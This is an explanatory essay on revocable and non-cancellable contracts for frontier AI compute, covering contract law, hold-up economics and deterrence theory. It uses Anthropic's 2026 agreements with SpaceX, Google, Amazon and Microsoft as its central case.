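# Revocable and Irrevocable Commitments in Contracts for Frontier AI Compute and Model Access

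## What it means for a supply commitment to be revocable

SpaceX can stop renting computing power to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, on 90 days' notice once an initial period has passed. Under a separate contract, Anthropic must pay Amazon for computing power for about ten years, whether or not it uses that power.

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Their developers rent or buy compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity or the right to use them for a time, from a few suppliers. Other companies and governments get access to the finished models through contracts with the developers. In both kinds of contract, a commitment is revocable if the supplier may lawfully end or suspend supply before the term is over. It is binding, or in lawyers' terms "irrevocable" or "non-cancellable", if a party cannot end it without breaking the contract.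 The distinction matters to AI governance because a right to cut off supply might be used to enforce conditions on how a customer builds or uses AI. Customers also care about it because a company that spends billions in reliance on a supply contract wants to know that the supply will last. Buyers and sellers of munitions, nuclear fuel and gas faced the same problem earlier.

### Degrees of firmness

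Supply at will is the loosest arrangement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model trade law that American states enact, a contract for repeated deliveries with no end date lasts for a reasonable time, but either party may end it at any time unless they agreed otherwise. The party that ends it must give reasonable notice, except where the contract ends on "an agreed event" (New York State Senate, *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination*, 2014). *Terminating Successive Contract Requires Reasonable Notice*, from the law firm Miller Canfield, describes a Michigan dispute over pump parts in which the buyer won damages at trial because the jury found that the seller had not given reasonable notice. The seller appealed.

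Termination for convenience is a contractual right to leave without showing fault by the other side. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the SpaceX agreements allow it from January and March 2027, when their fixed initial periods end. How freely a party may use the right depends on whether it supplies goods or services. *Termination for Convenience Under the Uniform Commercial Code* (Brown, Martini and Kennedy, 2014) explains that courts have required only reasonable notice for goods. For services, courts have often added a duty of good faith. A Maryland court accepted termination to avoid a meaningful financial loss but saw bad faith in a party that leaves merely to recapture an opportunity it had given up. Florida courts allow nearly any reason, including a more profitable deal elsewhere. Rented compute and online access to a model look more like services than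 goods, so a supplier that left because market prices had risen would probably have a weaker case in Maryland than in Florida. The right also creates a risk of hold-up, in which one side uses the other's investment in the deal to extract better terms.

A commitment that the supplier can suspend only on a stated condition is somewhat firmer than one it can terminate for convenience, because the supplier must wait for an event such as an unpaid bill, a security breach or a forbidden use. Supply pauses while the condition lasts, but the contract stays in force. How much the condition restrains the supplier depends on its wording. A clause that requires an invoice to be 30 days overdue restrains the supplier because anyone can check the date, whereas one that requires only the supplier's own belief that the customer has misused the service comes close to termination for convenience.

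To terminate for cause, a party must point to a breach by the other side, usually after giving notice and a cure period in which the other side may fix the breach. The Code uses "cancellation" only for this kind of exit and "termination" for one that needs no breach (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026). Both end the duties that neither side has yet performed, but a party that cancels keeps its claim for breach of the whole contract. Companies do not always follow this usage. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering uses "cancelled" for the SpaceX exit, which needs no breach.

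A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. The buyer can decline the goods but still owes the minimum payment. The Amazon contract is of this type, since Mint reports that Anthropic must make up any shortfall below the agreed minimum.

The hardest commitment to revoke is one that a party can end only if the other side breaches it, and often only if the breach is serious and the other side has failed to cure it. An ordinary clause on termination for cause may also list other grounds, such as insolvency or a change of owner. Anthropic's leases of equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom seem to be commitments of the stricter kind. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* reports that neither party may cancel them except in a default.

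### Whom a "non-cancellable" contract binds

Unlike the Broadcom leases, many contracts described as irrevocable do not bind both sides. In a finance lease, a financier buys equipment that the customer has chosen and rents it to the customer. Once the customer accepts the goods, its promises become "irrevocable and independent", in the words of the New York State Senate's *Irrevocable Promises* (2014). "Independent" means that the customer must keep paying even if it has a grievance about the equipment. The section does not give the financier's promises the same status. The word "irrevocable" in such a lease therefore protects payments to the financier but does not guarantee the customer working machines.

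A contract can also bind the supplier while leaving the buyer fairly free to end it. In 1970 the predecessor of the Laclede Gas Company arranged for Amoco to supply propane to housing developments in Jefferson County, Missouri, until natural gas mains reached them. Laclede could end the agreement on any anniversary of the first delivery, with 30 days' notice. Amoco had no right to end it. After a winter shortage and a dispute over a price increase, Amoco wrote in May 1973 that it was terminating. It argued that the contract lacked "mutuality" because only Laclede could cancel, and the trial court agreed. Judge Ross (1975), in *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company*, reversed that ruling for a federal appeals court, holding that one party can have a right to cancel even if the other does not.

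Ross wrote that if Laclede had kept a right to cancel immediately, at any time and for any reason, its own promises would have been illusory and there would have been no contract to enforce. But courts dislike that result, and a slight restriction on the right to cancel is enough to avoid it. Laclede could cancel only after the first year, on an anniversary, and with notice. By that standard, a 90-day notice period is easily enough to make a revocable commitment a real contract.

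One therefore has to ask whom each contract binds, and to what. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors its commitment to Microsoft is non-cancellable except for Microsoft's "uncured material breach". That term establishes when Anthropic may stop paying, but not how much capacity Microsoft must deliver, by what date, or on what grounds Microsoft may suspend it. In the same document, Anthropic warned that its compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by its suppliers. The warning is weak evidence that suppliers have the right to do these things, since they could also do them in breach of contract.

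### What a court gives when a supplier breaks its promise

A party that breaks a contract usually only has to pay money. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not. He cited the English judge Edward Coke, who reasoned that a man who promises to grant a lease intends to keep the choice of granting it or paying damages. Holmes admitted that Coke went further than judges of his own day would. He also acknowledged that courts sometimes order a person to act and imprison him if he refuses, but he thought these cases too few to build a theory on.

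On this view, a supplier with a ten-year obligation can still get out of it by paying damages. If a second customer offers more than the damages, or a government presses the supplier to stop, the promise alone will not keep the chips running. The damages may also be well below the buyer's real loss, because contracts often limit liability. Courts can read such limits narrowly, however. In a dispute over a long-term gas contract with the energy company Total, the court held that only "markedly clearer language" could have excused a complete failure to deliver, according to Bennett Jones' *Long Term Gas Supply Contract Litigation*.

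The same court thought the case suitable for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court may make such an order "where the goods are unique or in other proper circumstances". The official comment, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's right to specific performance or replevin*, loosens the old rule, under which the classic unique goods were heirlooms and priceless works of art. It gives as the typical modern case a contract for all of a customer's requirements or all of a producer's output, where the source is hard to replace, and it treats a buyer's inability to find a substitute as strong evidence for ordering performance. In a case summarised in the *Sales and Leases Outline*, a federal court in Texas applied the idea to alumina (aluminium oxide), which was scarce and produced by only a handful of companies,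 and on which the buyer's business depended. Courts in civil-law countries, such as those of continental Europe, are generally more willing to order performance, according to *Special Remedies*.

Laclede got its order too. Propane was then readily available on the open market, but Laclede could not readily buy a long-term supply. An expert testified that it probably would not find another supplier willing to sign a long-term contract, and its other propane contracts ran out in 1977 and 1981. Amoco objected that a court would have to supervise deliveries for years. Ross answered that supervision would be light and that the public interest in supplying the households was plain.

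A developer that lost its compute could use much of this reasoning. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to exceed the available supply of compute, which is close to saying that it could not replace a large supplier. But the Code's rule is about goods, so a court would have to extend it to what is mainly a service. A judge also may not see the same public interest in a training run as in heating fuel for mobile homes.

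Even a successful claim takes time. Amoco's termination was to take effect at the end of May 1973, and the appeals court ruled in July 1975. Deliveries had resumed in February 1974, but under a federal programme for allocating scarce propane rather than a court order. A buyer with a binding promise can therefore go without the goods when it most needs them, and even if it wins in court, it may receive money instead.

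### The right to stop and the ability to stop

A supplier may have the legal right to cut off a customer's access but no practical way to do it, or the reverse. Which is true depends largely on where the hardware or model is located after delivery.

Rented compute stays in a building that the supplier runs, so the supplier can shut the customer out, lawfully or not. The customer notices at once. Cutting off compute stops the next training run, but a customer that has a copy of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can take them to another data centre.

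A supplier can do little to take back chips it has sold outright, because the buyer owns them and keeps them in its own racks. The seller can refuse further shipments, repairs and perhaps software updates, but the chips already delivered will keep working unless someone has built in a way to disable them. The power to cut off a customer's use of chips depends more on where the chips are than on who owns them. A lessor that owns chips in a customer's data centre has a stronger legal claim to them than a seller would, but hardly more power to switch them off.

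A model that customers reach over the internet runs on servers that the developer owns or rents. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can end a customer's access by closing their account. Some customers reach a model through a cloud company instead, and the developer may need that company's help to cut them off. This arrangement is common. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

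A copy of the model's weights is the hardest thing for a developer to take back, because whoever holds it can duplicate the file and run the model without the developer. If the developer ends the licence, continued use becomes unlawful but is still possible. Preventing it would require an added technical safeguard, such as encryption that lets the weights run only on hardware the developer controls.

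Who has to go to court depends on who physically controls the compute or the weights. If a compute provider cuts off service, the customer must sue to restore it and bears the delay. A developer that wants its weights back must itself sue, and then find out whether the customer really deleted every copy. A right to revoke is therefore worth much more to the compute provider, so the same clause can be a serious threat in a cloud contract and have almost no effect in a licence for weights.

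### Promising to supply and promising to stop

A supply contract can require the supplier to deliver as long as the customer keeps to a condition, and to stop if the customer breaks it. The promise to deliver protects the customer, and the promise to stop protects other people, such as those whom an unsafe model might harm.

A discretionary right to revoke commits the supplier neither to continue nor to stop. Once the initial periods are over, the 90-day clause does not oblige SpaceX to keep supplying Anthropic, or to stop if Anthropic trains a model carelessly. The supplier can stop for commercial reasons and carry on when stopping would be expensive. A customer that breaches a safety condition may also be the supplier's largest source of income, so outsiders have little reason to rely on the supplier using the right against it.

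Under automatic revocation, supply stops when the trigger occurs, whatever the supplier then prefers. Laclede's agreement renewed itself each year unless Laclede gave notice, so the propane supply continued if nobody acted, whereas automatic revocation would end it. But even when a clause ends a contract automatically, the servers may keep running until an employee or a program turns them off.

A promise to stop supplying compute also depends on who can enforce it. Under the New York rule on finance leases, the customer can change or cancel an irrevocable promise only with "the consent of the party to whom the promise runs". If a compute supplier promises only its customer that it will cut the customer off, the two can agree to drop the clause once it becomes inconvenient to both. For the promise to hold, the supplier must make it to someone else, such as a government or another company,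 who wants it kept and can find out that the condition has failed.

Discretion also has advantages, because it lets a supplier overlook a late report or a harmless mistake. An automatic clause cuts off every customer, including hospitals, if the trigger is badly drafted or someone reports a breach that never happened. It therefore matters more who decides that the trigger has occurred as the cutoff becomes more automatic.

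## How a right to cancel changes what each party does

A supplier's right to cancel can change a customer's behaviour even if the supplier never uses it. A developer that rents compute has to adapt its software to the supplier's chips, move its data and plan its training runs around the promised capacity. Much of this is relationship-specific investment, spending that is worth much less if the deal with that supplier ends.

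Suppose a buyer must spend 60 to adapt to one supplier. After paying the agreed price, the buyer gains 100 if supply continues and nothing if the supplier revokes. If the chance of revocation is p, the buyer's expected gain is 100 × (1 − p), which covers the 60 only if p is at most 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the expected gain is only 50, so the buyer does not invest, even though the project would produce a surplus of 40 if supply continued.

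The limit also depends on how much of the investment the buyer could use elsewhere. If work worth 20 would carry over to another supplier, the expected gain becomes 100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p, and the buyer can accept up to a 50 per cent chance of revocation. A buyer that fears cancellation therefore has a reason to keep its software portable, even if software written for one supplier's chips would run faster.

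### Raising the price after the buyer has invested

The supplier can profit from the right without cancelling. Once the buyer has spent the 60, it cannot recover the money by refusing a new demand, so it compares the demand only with the 100 it would lose. If the supplier threatens to cancel unless the buyer pays another 70, the buyer does better to pay, even though it keeps only 30 of its 100 and ends up 30 worse off than if it had never invested. A buyer that expects a demand above 40 will not invest, even if it is sure that supply will continue.

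This is called hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explained it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The remaining $3,000 is a quasi-rent, the amount by which the owner's income exceeds what is needed to keep the press where it is. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press on the same site, so the first publisher can push the daily price down by almost $2,000 before the owner does better to switch. The owner has already paid for the press and needs the full $5,500 a day to recover its cost.

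The owner can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper with no other press loses heavily if printing stops, so the owner might allege breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs to demand more money. In a compute contract, the side that would find it harder to replace the other is more exposed to this. During a shortage, the supplier can rent its chips to someone else at a similar price, while the customer may find no comparable capacity. During a glut, a supplier that has built a data centre to one customer's design can be held up by that customer, as the press owner can be by the publisher.

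A binding contract does not fully prevent hold-up. Shavell's *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention* (2007) gives examples of people who threatened to break contracts already in force. James Gandolfini, the star of *The Sopranos*, threatened to stop filming and reportedly raised his pay from $400,000 to more than $800,000 an episode. In a 1902 case, a fishing crew in a remote part of Alaska threatened to quit during the short season and got its wages raised from $50 to $100, although a later article disputes the court's account of the facts.

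Shavell suggests several reasons why the other side gave in when it could have sued. The crew probably had too little money to pay damages, damages may fall short of the real loss, and the party threatening to breach may have claims of its own. Klein and colleagues add that the owner's threat to remove the press is credible even if removal is unlawful, because even a very short stoppage costs the newspaper a great deal. A binding contract still weakens the threat, since a supplier that carries it out risks having to pay damages. A right to terminate for convenience removes that risk.

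Hold-up also wastes resources. Shavell imagines a builder that chooses a needlessly expensive method, unfamiliar to its competitors, so that it can threaten to stop halfway and demand more money. Potential victims spend money on precautions, such as a spare engine for a barge or a standby press, and they invest less in their businesses. Courts can refuse to enforce a price increase when the supplier engineered the buyer's need. When costs have actually risen, Shavell prefers that courts limit the increase, because the supplier may need some increase to keep working. If a court sets the limit too low, the supplier may abandon a project that both sides would have wanted to finish.

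### The value of keeping capacity free

A supplier may also want to cancel because it has found a better use for its capacity. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that another customer will offer 30 more than the buyer pays. If the supplier would always accept that offer, the right to cancel is worth 9 to it on average. The buyer still invests, because 30 per cent is below its limit, but its expected surplus falls from 40 to 10. Since the right costs the buyer 30 and brings the supplier only 9, both would gain if the buyer paid between 9 and 30 for a binding promise. If the other customer would instead offer 120 more, the right is worth 36 to the supplier, and both could gain by keeping it and lowering the price by between 30 and 36.

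According to the theory of efficient breach, money damages lead the supplier to the right choice. A supplier that must pay the buyer's full loss of 100 will refuse an offer of 30 above the contract price. It will accept an offer of 120 above that price, pay the buyer 100 and keep 20, which leaves the buyer no worse off and moves the chips to the customer that values them most. Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, base this argument on Holmes's view of contractual duty. If the supplier could cancel for free, it would leave for an extra 30 even though the buyer would lose 100, unless the buyer paid it to stay.

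The theory works only if damages cover the whole loss. Goetz and Scott point out that damages tend to be too low, because the injured party cannot recover its legal fees or some interest, and may be unable to prove losses specific to its business. If a court would award only 50, the supplier would leave for any offer more than 50 above the current price.

*The Myth of Efficient Breach* (Markovits and Schwartz, 2011) raises a deeper objection, calling the theory "vacuous". If the parties can bargain freely, they reach the efficient result under any legal rule. Suppose the other customer offers 120 more and a court would order the supplier to perform. The supplier could buy its release from the buyer for between 100 and 120. The chips would still go to the other customer, and the legal rule would affect only how the supplier and the buyer split the extra 20. The theory therefore cannot explain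 why parties would choose damages over an order to perform.

Markovits and Schwartz also describe two moral criticisms, which they attribute to Daniel Friedmann, Seana Shiffrin and others. The critics think it unjust that the party that breaks its promise keeps the whole gain. They also think it incoherent for the law to let people bind themselves and then let them breach at a price set by a court. Markovits and Schwartz nevertheless defend damages, partly because damages can spare the parties the cost of renegotiating. *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues on economic grounds that courts should routinely order performance instead.

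For compute, the weakest part of the simple theory is its assumption that neither side invests in the contract. The buyer decides whether to spend its 60 by predicting how later bargaining will divide the gains. If it expects to keep too little, it will not invest, even though that bargaining may well give the chips to whoever values them most.

### Giving the customer security

A supplier that gives up its right to cancel may attract a customer that would otherwise not invest. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that a corporation can make promises because it has the "right to be sued." Few would lend to a company, or depend on its deliveries, if it could break its promises without consequence.

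The supplier can keep the right to cancel but agree to lose something if it uses that right. The economist Oliver Williamson called such a pledge a hostage in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and developed the idea in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the investment example, suppose the supplier must pay the buyer 60 if it cancels. The buyer's expected gain is then 100 × (1 − p) + 60 × p, which never falls below 60, so the buyer is willing to invest whatever the chance of revocation. A payment of 100 would also stop the supplier from leaving for any offer less than 100 above the current price.

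Williamson's own model concerns a buyer that may cancel after the supplier has invested. Suppose, using illustrative numbers in his formulas, that the supplier spends 15 on specialised equipment and later 20 to make the product. The product will turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, because it will make a sale only half the time and must recover its 15 from those sales. If the buyer forfeits 15 to the supplier when it cancels, the supplier can charge 35. The buyer will then take the product whenever it is worth more than the 20 it costs to make. A customer that accepts a take-or-pay clause gives its supplier similar protection and can expect a lower price in return.

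### Using a cutoff to enforce a condition

A supplier might also use its right to cancel to make a customer keep a promise, for instance to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Let g be what the customer gains by breaking the promise. Let d be the chance that someone detects the breach, c the chance that the supplier then really cuts the customer off, and L the customer's loss if it does. The threat deters the customer only if

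g < d × c × L.

Klein and colleagues argue similarly that, in ordinary business, a firm will not cheat a trading partner if it would gain less from cheating than it would lose in future profits when the partner ended the relationship. The inequality adds the possibility that nobody notices the breach, or that somebody does and the supplier does nothing.

| Situation | d | c | L | Expected loss | Does a breach worth 30 pay? |
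|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier decides | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| The supplier decides; another supplier replaces 80% of the loss | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Automatic cutoff | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Automatic cutoff and certain detection; another supplier replaces 80% of the loss | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Yes |

Suppose a customer would gain 30 by breaching a condition and lose 100 if its supplier cut it off. If a breach has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, and the supplier acts on 40 per cent of the breaches detected, the customer's expected loss is only 20, so it gains by breaching. An automatic cutoff raises the expected loss to 50 and deters the breach. But if a second supplier can replace 80 per cent of what the customer loses, the loss falls to 20 even when detection and cutoff are certain, and the breach is no longer deterred. A single supplier's right to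 cancel is therefore a weak way to enforce a condition when others will serve the same customer without it.

The supplier is often unlikely to cancel after a breach because it would lose the customer's payments. Schelling explains that a threat of this kind is useful before the breach, when it may deter the customer. After the breach, the threat has failed and carrying it out would hurt both sides, so both would like to avoid it. For example, the customer might offer the supplier a higher price to overlook the breach. The prospect of paying more might deter the customer a little, but the unsafe conduct would continue and the supplier would now profit from it.

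Schelling's remedy is to leave as little room as possible for discretion. A condition that anyone can check limits a supplier's freedom both to stop and to carry on. It is harder for the supplier to excuse a missed deadline for test results than "irresponsible" training. Schelling recalls that in 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The threat was not convincing because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

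Automatic revocation raises c to 1, as long as the mechanism works and nobody can switch it off. The supplier can also hand the decision to a third party. Schelling describes an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. An independent assessor who loses no revenue when the servers stop would be in this position. The arrangement can still fail if the supplier and the customer persuade or pay the third party to release them. Schelling notes that this risk is smaller when the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

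A smaller penalty can sometimes deter more than a larger one. Writing about foreign aid, Schelling thought that recipients would doubt a threat to end all assistance, because ending it would so obviously hurt both sides, but would more readily believe that each small misuse of funds would bring a small reduction. A compute supplier might have even odds of detecting a violation and, when it did, withhold half of the customer's capacity nine times in ten. If the customer lost 50 each time capacity was withheld, its expected loss from a violation would be 22.5, slightly more than the 20 from the full cutoff that the supplier would rarely impose.

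Courts may not enforce a large fine, even though it might seem simpler. Goetz and Scott explain that courts strike down clauses meant to deter a breach rather than estimate the loss from it, even if both sides agreed to them freely. They think courts should usually enforce such clauses when the bargaining was fair. Under the rule they criticise, a compute supplier would have trouble justifying a large fine for breaching a safety condition, because most of the harm might fall on people outside the contract.

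### The cost of mistakes and pretexts

A customer that has much to lose from a cutoff is easier to deter, but also easier to exploit. Klein and colleagues discuss the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez, which made its franchisees buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. A franchisee that lost the feeder would be left with equipment of little resale value, so it had a strong reason to maintain quality. But the arrangement would also have let a dishonest franchisor threaten franchisees that had done nothing wrong.

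Mistakes also make a threat less effective. Suppose an automatic clause wrongly cuts off one compliant customer in ten. If a cutoff causes a loss of 100, a customer that obeys the condition now expects to lose 10, while one that breaks it still expects to lose 50. The deterrent is the difference, which has fallen to 40. In the investment example, the same chance of error reduces the buyer's expected surplus from 40 to 30.

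A supplier may also accuse a customer of a breach because it wants the capacity back or a higher price. If mistakes ended supply 15 per cent of the time and pretexts another 30 per cent, the total of 45 per cent would exceed the buyer's limit of 40 per cent, and the buyer would not invest. During a shortage, the supplier can rent the capacity to someone else at a profit, so it has a reason to allege breaches that never happened, while during a glut it has a reason to overlook real ones. How strictly it enforces a safety condition may then depend more on the price of compute than on the danger.

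Williamson sees a similar danger with hostages, since the party that holds one may contrive a cancellation to keep it. One of his answers is to choose a hostage that the giver values but the holder has little use for. For a safety condition, this suggests that the supplier should not profit from a finding of breach. He also recommends knowledgeable arbitrators, and cites a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. If a party claimed that the terms had become unfair, the two companies had 60 days to settle before the claim went to arbitration. A 60-day delay is tolerable in a price dispute, but a dangerous training run could finish in that time.

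### Reputation, repeated dealing and outsiders

The inequality treats each breach as a single event between two parties, so it leaves out reputation. Klein and colleagues argue that a franchisor that terminates a franchisee without cause will find it harder to sell franchises later, and that the remaining franchisees will have less reason to maintain quality. A compute supplier that cancelled on a pretext could likewise expect new customers to demand lower prices or stronger guarantees. Reputation can also make a supplier more willing to act on a real breach, if it expects other customers to notice when it ignores one.

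Repeated dealing has a similar effect. Schelling points out that a party may carry out a threat, even when doing so hurts it, to teach the other side a lesson for next time. But the lesson is less useful as the relationship nears its end. Klein and colleagues note that if both sides know which period is the last, a party gains by cheating in that period, whatever the future rewards were supposed to be. Each side then has a reason to cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first. Klein and colleagues suggest that outside enforcers can prevent this, as can a brand name that cheating would damage. A compute customer near the end of its contract also has less to lose, so L falls even if the supplier is as ready to act as before.

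The inequality leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose a breach is worth 60 to the customer and does 500 of damage to other people. Even an automatic cutoff, with an expected loss of 50, will not deter the customer. A supplier with discretion has no financial reason to count the 500 when it decides whether to act, unless the victims can sue it or a government can fine it. The theory of efficient breach also leaves out this harm, since it includes only the two parties' gains and losses.

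## Anthropic's compute contracts with SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic buys compute under both revocable and binding contracts, so one can compare the two kinds for a single buyer. Its agreements with SpaceX are revocable, but it has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums over roughly seven to ten years. Most public information about these contracts comes from the prospectuses that SpaceX and Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public in 2026.

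### The 90-day exit

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's AI business, formerly the separate company xAI, had built it to train its own model, Grok. Anthropic gave the number of Nvidia chips (more than 220,000) but no price, term or exit provisions. SpaceX disclosed all three in its prospectus two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the three-year total at nearly $45 billion.

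A week later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described a much smaller commitment. In posts on X he called the arrangement a "180 day lease", after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, SpaceX would receive $45 billion over 36 months at the full rate, but at most $7.5 billion over six months. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center* reports his reason, which was that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became "super tight".

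Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that SpaceX then amended its prospectus to allow notice only after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have meant the contract's minimum length. Taken literally, his words would make that minimum about 270 days. The prospectus is more reliable because SpaceX was legally accountable to investors for its contents.

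The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the rest of the contracts private, including any safety conditions they may contain. American securities rules require a company to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". On 1 June SpaceX told the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission that the Anthropic agreements did not meet this test. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX argued that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers and that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with dependence.

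Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times before October. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic put its spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. The notice period stayed at 90 days, but neither party may cancel during initial periods that end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. The longer lock-in protects Anthropic for a few more months against a demand for a higher price.

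Published estimates of the earliest end dates differ because Anthropic disclosed the months in which the lock-ins end but not the days. Cape Fear Advisors gives early April and the end of May 2027, whereas the news site Infobae gives late April and late June. If a party gave notice on the day the lock-in ended, supply would stop between 1 April and 1 May for the January lock-in, and between 30 May and 29 June for the March one. These dates assume that nobody can give notice until the lock-in is over. If the contracts allow earlier notice that takes effect when the lock-in expires, they could end as soon as January and March.

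The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. Paying the full $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 to the end of June 2027 would cost Anthropic $21.7 billion, on top of the fees for earlier months. It could owe less, because one of the agreements could end by 1 May.

### Minimum payments to the cloud companies

In an amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic listed the minimum sums it must pay three cloud companies even if it leaves their capacity idle. Google's minimum was $121.3 billion, Amazon's was $110.0 billion and Microsoft's was $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that an amendment of 10 November raised the Microsoft minimum to between $47.2 billion and $49.2 billion. The Google minimum had been $114.5 billion in October. These minimums exclude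 another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031.

| Supplier | Period | Amount | How Anthropic can leave | How the supplier can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | May 2026 into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice after the lock-in | 90 days' notice after the lock-in |
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Mostly non-cancellable, except for a serious uncured breach | Not reported |
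| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Amazon's uncured material breach | Not reported |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | Microsoft's uncured material breach, or cancellation of undelivered capacity | Not reported |

Sean spreads the 2 November minimums evenly over the length of each contract and gets roughly $34 billion a year for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year under agreements that either side can end in 90 days. That is more than the three binding minimums together require, although Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with the cloud companies.

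The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, and the payment for a shortfall is called a true-up. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion for capacity it never used. It is unclear from press accounts whether the companies compare spending with the minimum each year or only at the end. A yearly test would be harsher because Anthropic would have to pay for a slow year even if its total spending later far exceeded the overall minimum.

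A true-up also discourages the buyer from changing supplier. Suppose Anthropic expects to fall short of its Amazon minimum, and another supplier offers the same capacity at half the price. Moving $1 billion of work to that supplier would increase Anthropic's total spending by $500 million, because it would still owe Amazon the $1 billion as part of the shortfall.

Anthropic can escape the Amazon minimum only if Amazon commits a material (serious) breach and fails to fix it. A court would probably not consider a few days' delay with one group of servers serious enough. Under the Microsoft contract, Microsoft delivers the capacity in tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that has not arrived without having to show that the delay is a material breach. This exit could prove useful because, as Sean notes, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents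 from other companies was running late.

A party with a discretionary right to revoke a contract may choose not to use it. Anthropic's $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, set a deadline for leasing a facility, which passed without a lease. According to TNOnline, this gave both companies the right to cancel, but neither had given notice by 10 November, and Anthropic said that it did not currently intend to.

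### When the suppliers may stop

Reporters have described Anthropic's rights to exit the three cloud contracts, but press accounts of the prospectus do not say when Google, Amazon or Microsoft may suspend or end service. The contracts are not public. Rijo (2026) reviews the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include two office leases, a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for cloud services. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file.

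The cloud companies almost certainly kept some right to suspend service, since a supplier is unlikely to agree to serve a customer for years after the customer stops paying. It is unknown whether they can also suspend service because of how Anthropic trains or uses its models.

Amazon's incentive to cut Anthropic off for a breach also depends on whether Anthropic would still owe the rest of the minimum. If it would, Amazon could stop the service and keep the income. That would make its threat to stop more believable than most such threats, but it would also give Amazon a reason to allege breaches. If the minimum lapsed, Amazon would lose about $11 billion a year by stopping the service, so Anthropic could expect it to overlook many breaches.

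Under one agreement in the exhibits, Broadcom lets Anthropic pay the rent on leased chips with notes, a form of debt, up to a limit of $42 billion. Notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent. The higher rate adds $40 million in the first year on $1 billion of notes. Broadcom presumably wanted to protect its money, not the public, but the clause resembles the small, repeated penalties that Schelling thought a recipient would find easier to believe than a threat to end all support.

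### Musk's statement about harm to humanity

Around the time of the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He said that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity." The programmer Simon Willison, who collected the posts, presumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

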